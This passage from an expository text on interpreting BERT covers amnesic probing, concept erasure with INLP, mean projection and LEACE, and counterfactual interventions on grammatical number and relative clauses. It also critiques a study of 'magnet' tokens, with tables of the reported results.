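The peak at layer 11 may have a simpler explanation. If a property is removed at layer 3, nine blocks remain that can restore it from other information, but after layer 11 there is only one. Elazar and colleagues' measurements support this. When they removed part of speech from visible words in the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6–13 points. When they removed it in higher layers, the loss was 17–46 points. BERT may therefore use part of speech at layer 3 even if removing it there has little effect, because later blocks can restore it.

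The random control also has a weakness, because it matches the number of directions removed but not how much the vectors vary along them. A direction that INLP chooses may carry far more variance than a random one, so removing it would do more damage whatever it encodes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared removal methods and found the opposite problem. In two of its three cases, removing random directions hurt the main task more than INLP did, which made the INLP results uninterpretable by Elazar and colleagues' own rule. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE, and models also recovered better with those methods when they got the correct labels back. The two methods gave very similar results, so the paper recommends starting with mean projection, which takes less computation.

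### A complete case: grammatical number

Lasri and colleagues chose a task that BERT can't do without using grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", BERT has to prefer "goes" to "go", which requires the number of "boy" rather than "keys". The sentences came from Wikipedia, and BERT was already known to do well on them.

They first trained linear probes to predict grammatical number, which worked almost perfectly for nouns and visible verbs at every layer. For masked verbs, the probes failed at layer 0, because every verb is replaced by the same [MASK] token, but they were nearly always right by the middle layers. The directions used by the noun and verb probes were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly at right angles later. Opposite directions make sense for input words, since a form such as "hit" can be a singular noun or a plural verb.

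They then removed number with INLP, either from the noun or from the masked verb, at one layer at a time. These are the losses in agreement accuracy, in points:

| Layer | Removed from the noun | Removed from the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions reduced performance by at most 1 point at every layer above 0. Removing the noun's directions from the masked verb, or the verb's from the noun, also barely reduced it. This second control is stronger because those directions hold information about grammatical number, but not in the form that BERT uses at that position.

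Up to layer 6, the prediction depends heavily on the noun's vector. From layer 10, it depends on the masked verb's vector, so the information must have moved before then. Lasri and colleagues place the transfer between layers 3 and 8 but acknowledge that removal alone can't identify the exact layers.

At layer 8, removing grammatical number from the noun lowers performance by 4 points, and removing it from the masked verb doesn't lower it at all, although a probe can read number from both. BERT can't have stopped using number for two layers, so removing it from one token at a time must miss much of that use. Copies probably exist in several tokens by layer 8, and attention can replace whichever one is missing. Removing number from the noun and the masked verb at the same time would test this.

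To trace how information travels from the noun to the masked verb, Lasri and colleagues also set attention weights to zero over a range of layers. When they blocked attention only from the masked verb to the noun, accuracy fell by about 10 points, and blocking layers 6–10 alone caused nearly all of this drop. When they blocked attention from every token to the noun, accuracy fell by up to 40 points, with the largest drop when they blocked layers 2–8. Blocking a single layer had almost no effect on accuracy.

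So most of the information can reach the verb through other tokens. The direct path may normally carry more than a quarter of it, though, because BERT could rely more on the indirect paths when the direct one is blocked. The 10 points are therefore a lower limit for the direct path. Blocking every path to the noun hides its meaning as well as its number, but the meaning should matter less for choosing between "goes" and "go".

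### Relative clauses: predicting the error

Removing information from a model's representations can only show that the model performs worse without it. Ravfogel and colleagues instead flipped the information to predict which mistake BERT would make. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the missing verb lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT uses the clause boundary, changing the missing verb's vector to encode "inside the clause" should make BERT choose a verb that agrees with "officers".

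They found the boundary directions with INLP, using 4,800 generated sentences for each of five types of relative clause and for two types of control sentence. All the verbs in these sentences were in the past tense, which rarely marks number in English. The directions were therefore unlikely to encode number itself, which would have made the test circular. They kept eight directions and set $\alpha$ to 4.

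Probes identified whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy at every layer above 0. Flipping this encoding had roughly the predicted effect only in layers 5–8. At layer 7, encoding "inside" raised the probability of the wrong verb form by 14 points, from about 8%. Encoding "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, encoding "outside" lowered the error by up to 16 points.

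The controls make this result convincing. The intervention had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Intervening along random directions produced only small changes that didn't follow the predictions. The improvement on BERT's own mistakes is harder to interpret because any disturbance tends to push a confident wrong answer back towards 50%, so the comparison with random directions matters most in that case.

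Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the others, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent the boundary partly in a general form. In BERT-large, the effect appeared in layers 12–17 of 24. Smaller BERTs, except the two-layer BERT-tiny, also showed it in one or two layers, but random directions disturbed these models more.

The results fit those of Lasri and colleagues well. BERT needs the clause boundary to choose the right noun, and flipping it affects its predictions in layers 5–8. The grammatical number on the masked verb starts to affect them at layer 9. This order is plausible, but it has not been measured, because the two studies used different sentences.

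### Magnets: a recent claim about function words

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, combine a geometric measurement with zeroing, and argue that BERT does handle syntax early and meaning late. To test whether a token is a magnet at a given layer, they compute the cosine between its vector and the vector of every token in the text, itself included, then fit a straight line that predicts vector length from cosine. The magnet's strength is $R^2$, the share of the variation in length that the line explains. The strength is positive if tokens in a similar direction are longer, which makes the magnet attracting, and negative if they are shorter, which makes it repelling.

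The measurements covered 100 English paragraphs in BERT and four GPT-style models. In the early layers, most strong magnets were repelling, and most were function words. The correlation between magnet strength and being a content word reached 0.8 in some models, then declined with depth. The balance of repelling and attracting tokens shifted in the middle layers, and in BERT's late layers most strong magnets were attracting.

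The definition of a magnet contains only a correlation, so a token can be called one without pushing or pulling its neighbours. Suppose three function words, including "the", have length 12 and cosines of 0.8 with each other, and three content words have length 16 and cosines of 0.3 with the function words. Then "the" is a repelling magnet with a strength of −0.95 because function words are short and resemble each other, even though "the" hasn't shortened anything.

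BERT's normalisation encourages such a pattern, although Liu and colleagues say that nothing in the transformer's architecture obviously does. It gives every vector the same length before the learned scale and shift, so a vector's final length depends almost entirely on its direction. This doesn't explain why function words stand out.

For the causal test, they fine-tuned BERT for part-of-speech tagging and for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They then zeroed all strong magnets ($R^2$ above 0.5) of one kind at one layer, or the same number of random tokens. These are the accuracies:

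| Layer and magnets zeroed | Tagging: magnets | Tagging: random | Sentiment: magnets | Sentiment: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, repelling | 6.8% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 77.9% |
| 2, repelling | 11.3% | 78.5% | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| 3, repelling | 42.7% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 89.6% |
| 10, attracting | 94.9% | 94.9% | 85.1% | 91.7% |
| 11, attracting | 94.9% | 94.9% | 76.3% | 91.0% |
| 12, attracting | 90.2% | 92.9% | 69.6% | 90.4% |

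Liu and colleagues conclude that early magnets matter for syntax and late ones for meaning. The contrast at layers 2 and 3 is large, but the test has several problems.

Tagging requires a label for every token, so zeroing removes words that the model has to label. The random-token control matches the number of words removed but not their type. Removing most of a sentence's function words also removes the best grammatical clues to the remaining words, since "the" often shows that a noun follows. An accuracy of 6.8% is too low to result from errors on the zeroed tokens alone unless nearly all tokens were magnets, so zeroing must also have harmed predictions for the tokens left intact. The magnets may have included [CLS], [SEP] and full stops, which many attention heads rely on. A fairer control would zero function words and special tokens that aren't strong magnets, and score only the tokens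 left intact.

The two tasks also have different chance accuracies. Guessing gets about half of the reviews right, so a sentiment accuracy of 61.1% at layer 1 has fallen roughly three quarters of the way to chance, and early magnets clearly matter for sentiment too.

The late results are hard to interpret for another reason. If the zeroing takes place after block 12, the tagger gives every zeroed token the same label. Its accuracy fell by only a few points, so the tagging model can't have had many strong magnets to remove. A sentiment classifier usually reads only the [CLS] vector. If this one does too, zeroing any other token after block 12 can't affect it, and the fall to 69.6% would come entirely from texts in which [CLS] was a magnet.

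The reported baselines are also inconsistent with the results. Liu and colleagues give an unmodified accuracy of 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, but tagging accuracy is still 94.9% after late zeroing. They probably swapped the two baselines, which would hardly change the conclusions.

A magnet is a relation between the lengths of token vectors and the angles between them, so a direct test would give all the vectors at a layer the same length and keep their directions. This would remove every magnet without deleting any words. If tagging still worked, the early losses would be due to the missing words, not to magnetism.

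### How interventions mislead

**Collateral damage** is likely whenever the property correlates with something else. If most subjects in the sample come early in the sentence, removing "subject" also removes some information about position. LEACE doesn't prevent this, because it minimises the total change to the vectors and has no way to select which correlated information to keep. The best protection is to use a sample without the correlation, as with Ravfogel and colleagues' past-tense verbs, and to test the model on a second task that shouldn't need the property.

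An edited vector can also be one that the model never produces. Later blocks may then react to the vector being unusual rather than to the missing property. Ravfogel and colleagues saw signs of this at $\alpha$ = 8, where errors rose even in the control sentences. One can check for this by comparing edited and unedited vectors on their length and their distance to the nearest real vectors. Repeating the intervention at several strengths also helps, because an effect that appears only at the largest strength is suspect.

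**Later layers can compensate** for an erasure, which makes a used property look unused. To limit this, *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which fits and applies an eraser at every layer in turn, so that each block starts from vectors without linear information about the property. This prevents the compensation that made the layer results in amnesic probing unclear, but the unintended damage from each edit accumulates, and the result no longer shows which layer mattered.

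A null result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, their edits are linear but BERT's blocks are not, so BERT may use a property in a nonlinear form that the edits don't change. Before concluding that BERT ignores phrase boundaries, for example, one would want to remove information about them from every token at every layer, then test the model on a task that requires it.
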